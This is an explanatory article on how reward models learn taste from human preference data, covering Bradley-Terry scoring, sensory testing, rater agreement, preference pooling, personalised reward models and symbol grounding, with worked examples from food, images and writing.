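# Learning taste from human preference data: what reward models can and cannot judge about food, images and writing

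## Reward models, preference data and the meanings of taste

A reward model is a neural network that gives an output, such as a paragraph, a picture or a recipe, a single score predicting how much people will prefer it. Developers train it on preference pairs, which are pairs of items labeled with the one a person preferred. The trained model can score millions of outputs that people don't have time to judge, and developers use these scores to train chatbots and image generators, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The technique is meant for qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule. No program can check whether a poem is good the way it can check a sum, but readers can say which of two poems they prefer, and a network can learn regularities from many thousands of such answers.

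Taste, in food as in art, is a quality of this kind, so one might expect reward models to learn it. Food is the hardest case because a model trained on text and images has no direct access to flavor or smell, whereas a model that scores short stories takes the story itself as input.

### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways of collecting preference pairs. A paid annotator reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. A chat service occasionally shows a user two drafts and records which one they pick. The image generator Midjourney returns several pictures for every request, and the company trains on the user's selection. Some collectors also ask how much better the winner is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point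 scale in its early work, which rules out ties. Before training, though, developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice, which discards the strength of the preference.

A choice between two items shows only that one was preferred to the other, and both may be poor. Choices also reflect biases that have little to do with quality. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, as well as the outsized influence of a text's opening words. A model trained on those choices learns these biases along with the taste.

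To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with the textbook, derives it step by step. Give every item a positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the two strengths combined. A network's output can be negative as well as positive, so write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

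$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a model gives one soup recipe a score of 2.0 and another 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the model predicts that people will choose the first recipe with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or about 77% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would also give 77%. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scale has no zero that separates good soup from bad.

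Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. That measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If a diner picks the soup with the score of 2.0, the loss is 0.26. If she picks the other, it is 1.46. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Each choice pushes on the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.23 if she picks the higher-scored soup and 0.77 if she picks the other. If 77 out of 100 choices go to the first soup over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.2. The gap is the same whether every diner picks the first soup 77% of the time or 77 diners always pick it and 23 never do.

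Developers have tried to make the loss reflect how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the score gap and made it larger for stronger preferences, which trains the model to widen the gap for those pairs. Lambert reports that they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at scale.

Most reward models begin as a pretrained language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers add one small layer that takes the network's internal state at the end of the item and outputs a single number. They commonly train on the preference data only once, because repeated passes risk fitting the quirks of the particular pairs. The reward model accepts the same inputs as its base model, which are text, or text and images if the base is a vision-language model, so it cannot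 take food itself as input.

Reward models built this way don't all end up with the same preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had it score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. How one reward model scores recipes or paintings is therefore weak evidence of how another will score them.

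### Four things called taste

A woman drinks black coffee. She finds it very bitter, and she loves it. She expects most of her guests to want milk, and she thinks the roaster did a careless job. In ordinary English, "taste" can refer to all four of the things she has done: perceiving an attribute, liking something, predicting what others will like, and judging quality as a critic would. These are separate, so she could be right about any one of them and wrong about the rest.

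The narrowest meaning of taste is perception. Olive Oil Times' *Olive Oil Tasting Basic Vocabulary* defines taste as the sensation that arises when soluble substances stimulate the gustatory papillae, the small bumps on the tongue. Questions about perception, such as how salty or sour something is, have something close to right answers, but questions about liking do not. Sensory scientists use different people to measure the two. *Sensory Data Publications*, the Society of Sensory Professionals' guidance for researchers who want to publish in the field, rules out using trained panellists to measure liking. These panellists are trained to rate intensity consistently and set aside their own preferences, so they represent ordinary eaters poorly.

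Predicting what other people will like is a separate skill, and reward models are built to do it without having to like anything themselves. For example, the prompt in *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) gives the model the ingredient lists and nutrition facts of two products and instructs it to predict which would rank higher if 100 omnivores ate both in a blind taste test. A good caterer makes such predictions daily from knowledge of people and food, without tasting every dish. A model might do the same, to the extent that people have written about what they enjoy.

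The critic's judgement is a claim about the work that she can defend with reasons, and it may go against popular opinion. She can find a novel excellent without enjoying it. A reward model trained on a crowd's choices provides no information about that judgement except where critics and the crowd happen to agree. Training it on critics' choices would help, but the model would then predict what critics choose, including the effects of any fashions and blind spots they share.

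Researchers sometimes conflate these meanings. In *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) had people rate the taste, smell, texture and sound of food in photographs. The paper at one point describes the ratings as sensory intensity, but the scale ran from "very bad" to "very good", so it measured liking, and a dish could score high for being mild.

### What the judge had to go on

A label also depends on what the judge did before giving it. Some judges of food read a description, some look at a picture, and some eat the food. For an essay or a painting, the judge can read or view the work itself. A data file may record all of these judgments as numbers from one to nine under the same column heading.

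For food, the important distinction is between expected liking, which is how much people think they would like something they have only read about or seen, and tasted liking, which is how much they like it after eating it. FoodSense falls in the first category. Its 8,382 participants looked at photographs from the review site Yelp and rated the "likely" taste of the food. They could answer that they were unable to tell from the picture, but for taste they did so only about 4% of the time. A model that learns to match such ratings has learned what a photograph leads people to expect, which is useful for a restaurant menu. It has not learned whether the dish has enough salt, because the raters never tasted it.

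*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction models against judgements by people who ate the food. The data come from NECTAR, an organisation that runs large tastings of plant-based meat and dairy products, with at least 100 ratings for each product. NECTAR's tasters rated overall liking, among other things, but the ranking that models must reproduce is of similarity to the animal product, such as how close a plant-based sausage comes to a pork one. Similarity is a major driver of liking in this market, but a taster who dislikes pork sausage could rate a close imitation high on similarity and low on liking.

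Writing and images are simpler cases. A person judging a story reads the same words the model receives, so if the model fails to predict that person's preference, the cause cannot be that it lacked the text.

### Sensory panels and liking scales

The food industry measured taste long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Sensory evaluation of alternative proteins*, Nolden, Bomkamp and colleagues (2025) group the traditional methods by what they measure. Discrimination tests establish whether people can tell two products apart. In a triangle test, for instance, a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and must find the odd one out. Descriptive analysis establishes how products differ, and affective tests establish how much consumers like them.

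Descriptive work usually takes a small trained panel, whose members practise until they can rate, say, bitterness consistently. Researchers have used panels of 4 to 18 people, according to the Society of Sensory Professionals. For consumer tests of liking, the society recommends at least 100 people, and 300 to 600 or more if a company wants to back up an advertising claim. In both kinds of test, the organisers hide the brand, often behind a three-digit code, and vary the serving order, because each sample affects the next. They also limit the number of samples in a day, since palates tire. Thomas and colleagues cite prices of $2,100 for a university panel of 20 people and $18,000 to $85,000 for an outsourced consumer test, so a model that could stand in for a panel, even roughly, would find buyers.

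The standard instrument for measuring liking is the nine-point hedonic scale, which runs from "dislike extremely" (1) through "neither like nor dislike" (5) to "like extremely" (9). Food scientists had been using it in the same way for 60 years when Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2015) reappraised it in *The 9‐point hedonic scale and hedonic ranking in food science*. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, separates liking from preference in its guide to tests of two unbranded products. Liking is measured by a score for each product, and preference by a forced choice between the two, with or without a "no preference" option. The two measures can give different results, since two soups can both average 7 even if most people pick the same one when made to choose, and people can divide evenly between two soups that they all dislike.

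Formats also differ in how much information each answer gives. In another standard, ASTM gives the example that ticking "sweet" or "not sweet" provides less information than ranking products from least to most sweet, and that ranking provides less than rating the intensity of sweetness directly. A preference pair is a ranking of only two items, so it provides relatively little information. People who collect preference data accept this because comparisons are easy to make, and they compensate by collecting many of them.

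### Accuracy, agreement and the ceiling

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the item people preferred above the other. Guessing gives 50%. Five soups form ten pairs, so a model that ranks them correctly except for swapping two neighbours scores 90%. A reported accuracy means little without knowing what counts as the right answer. Suppose diners divide 60 to 40 over a pair. If the right answer is one diner's choice, a model that doesn't know who is choosing can't average more than 60% on that pair. A model can in principle reach 100% if the right answer is instead the soup with the higher average rating, even though 40% of the diners disagree with it.

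As a human baseline, Thomas and colleagues checked how often individual tasters ordered two products the same way as the average of the other tasters. The median taster scored .650, and in at least a quarter of cases the score was .50 or lower, no better than chance. Averaging tasters together raised the score to .685 for a panel of three and .725 for a panel of five. The tasters were ordinary consumers who had just eaten the food, so missing sensory input does not explain their weak scores.

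These numbers stem from low inter-rater agreement, meaning that different people often rate the same item differently. One common measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the NECTAR tasters it was .077. A related measure, single-rater reliability, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items themselves rather than from the raters or chance.

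Low agreement does not make an average useless. Take an invented case in which the single-rater reliability is .10, so that for every 1 part of variation due to the foods there are 9 parts due to everything else. Averaging over 20 independent raters leaves the 1 part alone and divides the 9 by 20, which makes 0.45. The reliability of the average is then 1/1.45, or about .69. The Spearman-Brown formula states this for any number of raters $k$ and any single-rater reliability $r_1$:

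$$r_k=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

The FoodSense ratings follow this pattern. Ishraq and colleagues found that ratings of a food's expected sound had a reliability of .101 for a single rater and .699 for the average of about 21 raters. For expected taste, the figures were .169 and .813. A reliability of .813 means that a new group of similar people, looking at the same photographs, would produce much the same averages, even if its members disagreed with one another. It does not show what the food tastes like.

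Even an average keeps some noise, so a model can match it perfectly only by luck. The best accuracy one can expect is called the reliability ceiling. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the raters into two halves at random and measuring how well the halves agree. Thomas and colleagues used this method to estimate a ceiling of .825 for TasteBench, and they compare a model's accuracy with the range from .650, the median taster's accuracy, to .825. The ceiling is approximate because both halves are noisy. A perfect model would add no noise of its own, so it could agree with the full panel somewhat more often than the halves agree with each other.

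The Spearman-Brown calculation treats everything that raters do not share as noise. Some of it is noise, as when a taster is tired or her hand slips on the scale. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift over time and change with the framing of the question, so the same person may answer differently next week. But some differences between raters are stable, such as one taster's lasting hatred of coriander. The quick-start edition of the Good Food Institute's *Sensory evaluation of alternative proteins* advises looking at the spread of the ratings as well as the mean, because a wide spread can be a sign of distinct groups of consumers.

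Learning taste from preference data is difficult because people differ and the data lacks sensory input. A pooled score, fitted to many people's choices as if they came from one person, may describe none of them. Thomas and colleagues argue that text and images cannot fully capture texture, taste or smell. If the taste depends on something a description leaves out, more labels of the same kind will not supply it. Either obstacle can occur without the other. Readers disagree about a poem even though the model receives the full text. A hundred tasters may all find a soup far too salty, but a model can't tell that from a recipe that says only "season to taste".

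## Theory: averaging many people's tastes into one score

Pooling many people's choices averages out their occasional mistakes if they share a taste. But when their tastes differ, the pooled score may not match any real person's taste. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person such a score describes a "mythical" user.

### Two groups and one number

Suppose 60% of tasters choose dish A over dish B nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. Across everybody, A wins this share of the comparisons:

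$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1=0.58$$

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the choices reproduces that rate with a score gap of $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or 0.32. Fitted to each group separately, it would give gaps of +2.2 and -2.2. A gap of 0.32 describes someone with only a slight preference between the dishes, but everyone in this population has a strong one. The average of the two groups' gaps, weighted by group size, would be 0.44. The pooled gap is smaller because pooling averages probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry curve flattens towards 0% and 100%, which reduces the weight of strong preferences.

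The pooled score correctly identifies the dish most people prefer. A canteen that can serve only one of the dishes should serve A if it wants as many people as possible to get the one they would choose. The score is much less useful for predicting individual choices. Always predicting A is 58% accurate, while a model that knew each taster's group would reach 90%. The average training loss per choice is 0.693 for guessing, 0.680 for the pooled model and 0.325 for the model that knows the groups, so the pooled model achieves about 3.5% of the improvement over guessing that is possible when the groups are known.

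Collecting more single answers would not reveal the groups, because near-indifferent tasters who all pick A 58% of the time produce the same win rate. Asking each taster twice would distinguish the two populations, since tasters repeat their answers 82% of the time in the divided population and 51% of the time in the indifferent one. Pooled training misses this evidence because it ignores which answers came from the same person.

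A choice between two options also doesn't record how strongly the chooser prefers one. Suppose 60% of diners rate a soup 7 with coriander and 6 without, while 40% rate it 1 with coriander and 7 without. The coriander soup wins 60% of the choices, but its average rating is 4.6, against 6.4 for the plain soup. A cook using preference pairs would therefore add coriander, while one using average ratings would leave it out.

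### The compromise that nobody ordered

Many qualities of food have a best level, and more is worse beyond it. Take a drink whose sweetness runs from 1 to 9, with one half of the tasters wanting 3 and the other half 7. If displeasure grows with the square of the distance from a taster's ideal, the average displeasure at sweetness $x$ is

$$\tfrac12(x-3)^2+\tfrac12(x-7)^2=(x-5)^2+4$$

This is lowest at 5, where it equals 4, and it rises to 8 at 3 or 7. So a drink at 5 is the best single product, even though every taster would rather have a different one.

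That answer depends on squaring the distance. If displeasure were proportional to distance, every level from 3 to 7 would do equally well. If people bought only drinks within one point of their ideal, nobody would buy a drink at level 5, but half the market would buy one at level 3. A company that knows only the average rating of its medium-sweet drink can't tell which of these cases applies.

Pairwise choices may not even identify the compromise. If half the tasters want a drink at 3, half want one at 7, and all of them always choose the drink nearer their ideal, every pairing of drinks at 3, 5 and 7 splits 50 to 50. A pooled Bradley-Terry model then gives all three the same score. The result changes if tasters are inconsistent and each chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a personal score that falls by a quarter of the squared distance from their ideal. Those who want 3 choose it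 over 5 about 73% of the time, because their scores for the two are close, while those who want 7 choose 3 over 5 only about 5% of the time. Overall, 5 beats 3 in 61% of comparisons. Inconsistent choices reveal more because people choose against their own preference more often when it is weak, so how often they do so indicates how strong the preference is.

### What a pooled score ranks by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out exactly what happens when developers fit one score to people who differ. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but never reaches the model, such as who made it or on which day of the week. They proved that the fitted scores put items in the order of their Borda count, which is the average probability that an item is preferred to the others in the set:

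$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b)$$

Borda count is an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each item any score, with a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit exists. Real reward models only roughly meet these conditions, because data are finite and a network that raises one item's score also raises the scores of similar items.

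Averaging an item's percentile in each person's own ranking is an equivalent way to calculate the Borda count. An item therefore scores well if most people rank it above most others, and how strongly they prefer it makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with items numbered from 0 to 1. Items below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Items from 0.8 up were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. Item 0.9 was therefore worth more on average than item 0.7 (0.9 against 0.7), but its Borda count was lower (about 0.5 against 0.8). The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, so the divisive items that were best on average ranked below items that everyone found fairly good. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this property with chatbots that feel like "the safe average".

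Whether ignoring intensity is a fault depends on the case. It wronged the people who cannot stand coriander, but a rule that always followed intense feelings would let a few people decide what everyone eats. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled order matches the order of average value if people's deviations from an item's average value are independent from item to item and have the same distribution for every item, as with ordinary random noise. Pooling is therefore safest for dishes that are about equally divisive. They also proved that, in general, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average value.

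The score has the same flaws as the voting rule behind it. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people prefer blue. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. Including a flavour that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of two others wins. The three who prefer blue could also make it win by falsely ranking red last, which changes the count to blue 6, green 5 and red 4. Tasters paid by the hour have little reason to lie like this, but a producer voting on his own cheese does.

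### Unanimity, majorities and cycles

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined whether fitting one score to many people's preferences meets two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one item to another, the preferred item gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores reproduce that ranking. They assumed that a score is a weighted sum of an item's features, with the same weights for every item, and that each person's own ranking also comes from such a sum. They proved that under these assumptions fitting can violate both requirements, even with complete rankings from everyone. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

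The counterexample uses three biscuits, whose sweetness and crunch are measured relative to a plain one that scores 0 on both. The second biscuit scores 1 on both, and the third scores 2 for sweetness and 1 for crunch. Six tasters in ten value sweetness and crunch equally, so they rank the third biscuit first and the plain one last. The other four dislike sweetness and don't care about crunch, so they rank the biscuits in the reverse order. The best-fitting weights are 0.27 for sweetness and 0 for crunch.

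If we add a near-copy of each biscuit, and make the copy of the plain one slightly less sweet and crunchier by a slightly larger amount, everybody prefers this copy to the original, one group because it is crunchier and the other because it is less sweet. The near-copies hardly change the weights, so the fitted score still depends almost entirely on sweetness and ranks the copy below the original. Ranking this pair correctly would barely reduce the loss because the two biscuits are so alike, so the big differences, on which the tasters disagree, determine the weights.

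If each item's score could be set independently, an item that everybody preferred would always have the higher Borda count, and the unanimity failure could not occur. A reward model can't work this way because it has to score items that nobody has compared yet. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that more flexible formulas don't necessarily prevent the failure, which persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They could rule it out for weighted sums when the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space evenly and the compared items are always equally far apart. For biscuits, this would mean varying crunch by itself as much as sweetness. Majority consistency can fail even under these conditions.

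The majority result matters more for taste. Hollender and Kraiczy treat a handful of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as voters, and they point out that agreement on a comparison becomes increasingly unlikely with many raters. A few hundred diners will seldom be unanimous. But majorities are common, and a pooled score can contradict them even when they are consistent with one another.

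Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It counts how many rivals each item beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the item with the highest count among those the features allow there, and the rule never reverses a unanimous preference. They present it as theory and claim no improvement on existing reward models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that pooled fitting also respects majorities if the data are collected so that a single person labels each comparison.

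A group's majority preferences do not always form a ranking. Suppose one taster ranks three soups A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and any score must contradict at least one of the three majorities. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities do not form cycles if everyone has one favourite point on a single scale and likes options less the further they are from it. Preferences about sweetness alone fit that description, but whole dishes differ in many ways at once, so cycles remain possible.

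Violated axioms don't tell a cook how much enjoyment has gone missing. Gölz and colleagues put a number on that. They give every item a value between 0 and 1 for each person and divide the best achievable average value by the average value that a method actually delivers. The worst such ratio over all possible populations is the method's distortion. It depends on a number $\beta$ that measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta=5$, a person offered something worth 1 to her and something worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

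$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta=5$. For some population, then, any method delivers at most about 40% of the satisfaction that someone who knew everybody's tastes could have provided. For large $\beta$, the distortion of pooled fitting is at least about twice this minimum. These are worst cases, constructed to be bad, and no one has shown that real diners come near them.

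### Finding the groups

If anonymous choices come from several groups, a model might try to recover the groups and learn a separate score for each. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single score with a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, weighted according to the request. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three items are necessary. *MoPLEx* (2026) sets a higher minimum of $2k$ items per ranking for $k$ groups, so two groups require at least four items and three groups at least six. In an artificial test with a small language model, short rankings failed to recover the groups and longer ones succeeded.

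*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Except in rare coincidental cases, pairwise comparisons are enough to identify two groups if there are at least five items and people have compared every pair. Five items are needed because there must be at least as many win rates as unknowns. Five dishes give ten win rates, and two groups have nine unknowns: four score gaps for each group and the share of people in one of them. Four dishes give only six win rates for seven unknowns. This count assumes exact win rates, but a tasting provides only estimates.

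A simpler model gives each item an average and a spread, so it can show when a dish is divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such a model, and in their artificial data it correctly assigned a wide spread to the items above 0.8. But pairwise comparisons cannot determine the scale of the averages and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that adding two yes-or-no questions about each item, asking whether it meets a lower and a higher standard, is enough to determine both. In a tasting, these could be "Would you finish this?" and "Would you order it again?".

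Sensory scientists have an easier task because they keep each taster's ratings together. Each consumer rates several products, and the analyst groups consumers whose ratings rise and fall together. The best-known case is Howard Moskowitz's work for the pasta sauce brand Prego. According to Malcolm Gladwell's *The Ketchup Conundrum* (2004), Moskowitz looked for groups in the ratings instead of one best sauce, and found that some people liked their sauce plain, some liked it spicy, and some liked it extra-chunky, a kind that no one was selling. Sorting procedures will divide any ratings into groups, even random ones, so a company should check that the groups reappear when the same people taste again.

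### Whose taste should count

None of this settles whose tastes a score should represent. One option is the whole crowd, which suits decisions that bind everyone. If a school kitchen makes only one soup, it is hard to justify choosing the one that most pupils like less. But the crowd's taste depends on who is in it, so whoever recruits the tasters has a large influence on the result. If the proportions in the first worked case were reversed, so that 40% favoured A and 60% favoured B, the dishes would swap ranks even though no individual's taste had changed.

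In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but thought it absurd to give all feelings equal authority. His standard was the joint verdict of qualified critics, people with good sense, fine perception and practice who have compared many works and put prejudice aside. To show that fine perception is real, he retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at both men until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. For a reward model, Hume's standard would mean taking labels only from qualified critics.

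No fact about a wine can prove that someone is right to like it, but a critic should at least score the same wine consistently. Robert Hodgson, a winery owner and retired professor, tested this at the California State Fair. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) reports four years of his trials. Organisers hid three glasses from the same bottle in flights of about 30 wines, which they served to panels of four judges. Only about one judge in ten gave all three glasses scores within the same medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

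These were experienced judges at a serious competition, so reputation is evidently a poor way to find Hume's critics. Selecting the consistent tenth may not work either, since Hodgson told the *Observer* in 2013 that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next. Fatigue may explain part of the result, because the judges tasted thirty wines in one sitting. A panel's joint verdict, which is what Hume asked for, is also steadier than any one member's. Hodgson's study therefore counts more against trusting a single wine judge's score than against averaging many.

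Even ideal critics might not agree. Hume allowed that differences of temperament, age and culture are blameless, and noted that a reader may favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Averaging those three readers' tastes would again describe a reader who doesn't exist. For anything a person consumes alone, the relevant taste is that person's. A streaming service or recipe app doesn't need to settle what is good for everybody if it can learn what each user likes.

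### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model takes the judge as an input along with the item. Training a separate network for every person would need far too many choices from each, so most designs share nearly everything and learn a brief description of the individual. In variational preference learning, or VPL, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, one network reads a sample of a person's past choices and turns it into a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model receives those numbers together with the item. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took a simpler route in *LoRe*. Their method learns a few reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$ from everybody's choices and describes person $u$ by a set of weights on them:

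$$r_u(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,r_k(x)$$

One function might favour sweet dishes and another sour ones, and a new user's choices need only determine the weights.

In a simple case this takes very few choices. Suppose a model already knows the tastes of the two groups described at the start, but not which group a new taster belongs to. Before seeing any of her choices, it predicts her decision between A and B correctly 58% of the time. After seeing one such choice it is right 82% of the time, and after three about 88%, close to the maximum of 90%. Real users have to make more choices, because actual tastes differ in more than one way and many comparisons reveal little about the difference that matters.

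For *PALATE*, a project at the photo-app company Meitu, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) had 25 volunteers rank three professional retouches of each of 1,000 portraits under five aesthetic styles. Their model adds together a score shared by all users, a correction for the user's style category and a small individual correction of 128 numbers. Tested on six people and 200 portraits not used in training, it predicted 72.83% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 58.06% for PickScore, the best of the existing scoring models they tried. HPS v2, trained on a crowd's choices between images, scored 37.14%, worse than guessing.

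Personalisation accounts for very little of that lead. The shared score alone reached 71.83% accuracy, and adding the correct style category raised that by one point. Assigning users to the wrong category lowered accuracy to 69.92%, which suggests that the categories capture real differences in taste. The individual correction added only 0.11 points after 50 rankings from a new user. A simpler version, without safeguards against overfitting, lost about a point over the same 50 rankings. The volunteers may have agreed about most retouches, or their remaining differences may have been mostly noise. Having the same people rank the same portraits again would help to distinguish these explanations.

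Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more from each person. Two PhD students each rated 2,000 machine-written research ideas on a five-point scale of liking, and the team trained one reward model per student. Tested on ideas for requests held out of training, each student's own model did best, but the other student's model was not far behind:

| Whose ratings the models had to predict | Own model | Other student's model |
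|---|---|---|
| PhD student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD student 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% |

Individual training raised accuracy by about two points for one student and five for the other. Most of what the models learned was common to both students, which is less surprising given that they came from the same laboratory. Models trained on the ratings of three language models predicted the students' preferences less accurately, at 46% to 67%, but those models also received a literature review as input, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

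Gu and colleagues then used the reward models to train idea generators. The two students each compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One student preferred the generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Neither result is strong evidence, because 30 coin tosses give 19 or more heads about 10% of the time and 17 or more about 30% of the time. The students also did not judge ideas from each other's generators, so it is unclear whether the ideas suited each student's taste or were simply good.

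Personalisation has limits that better training won't remove. A taster who has made no choices yet gets the pooled score, or the score of whatever group the system assigns to her. PALATE's one-point gain from the style category depended on having each test user's category. Asking new users a few well-chosen questions gives them personalised scores sooner, but a person whose taste resembles nobody's in the training data will still get poor predictions, because no mixture of other people's tastes matches hers.

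Even if each member of a family has an accurate reward model, someone still has to decide how to combine their scores when they share a pot of soup. Their choices don't show whether the daughter dislikes mushrooms more than the father likes them, because each person's scores are on a separate scale.

Personal data also cannot supply what a description of the food leaves out. If a man's liking for a soup depends on a detail that the recipes omit, a personalised model will treat his ratings as noise.

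## Theory: how much of a taste a description can carry

Even if everyone liked the same food, so that a pooled score described each person perfectly, a model that reads recipes could not taste the food. Some philosophers and linguists argue that a system without senses cannot understand words such as "sour". Even if they are right, a reward model may still be able to judge taste, because it only has to predict what people will choose, and it is not obvious that this requires knowing what sourness is like.

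### Words defined by other words

The symbol grounding problem is how words can get their meaning from anything other than more words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition consists of more words she doesn't know. He thought an adult might just manage it, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages with the help of their first language and their experience of the world, but that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way. Taste words have the same problem if "sour" is defined using "acid", "acid" using "vinegar" and "vinegar" using "sour".

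Harnad's solution was to tie a basic set of words to the senses. A person forms internal copies of the patterns that things make on her sense organs, which lets her tell two samples apart. She also learns which features of those patterns distinguish a category, which lets her name it. Other words can then be defined using the basic ones. Someone who has tasted lemon and honey can learn the name of a drink that combines them without having tasted the drink.

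Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a model trained on text alone cannot learn what anything means. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It has never encountered anything on land, but it learns to predict replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can handle small talk, but when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it can't connect "stick" or "bear" with any object. Bender and Koller add that listening for longer would make no difference, because the octopus needs a different kind of data.

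Bender and Koller's argument has proved a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got a useless reply, but current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, perhaps because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Current chatbots are not a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone, though, because their training usually includes human feedback and often images.

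The argument also applies less to reward models than it first appears. Bender and Koller restrict it to training on text alone, and they allow that data linking text to something outside language could teach meaning, to the extent that the data reflects it. One of their examples is computer code stored with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Choices between foods that people have eaten are data of this kind, because each choice records a reaction to the food itself, although only as a single yes or no. Choices between recipes that people have only read don't record any reaction to eating the food.

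Text may also contain more about the senses than the dictionary example suggests. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, ask how much of an extinct alien species' perceptual world one could recover from its writings. Some of it should be recoverable, because people use words for similar sensations in similar ways. Cooks substitute vinegar for lemon and balance either with sugar, so the two words appear in similar sentences. A model can learn from this that lemon is closer in taste to vinegar than to honey.

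Enough similarity comparisons determine how a set of colours or tastes is arranged, just as a table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map, although the map may come out rotated or mirrored. Marjieh and colleagues reconstructed the colour wheel from a language model's similarity judgements, but found weaker agreement between models and people for taste. Such a map leaves out what sourness feels like, but it can still help predict that people who enjoy one sharp drink will enjoy another.

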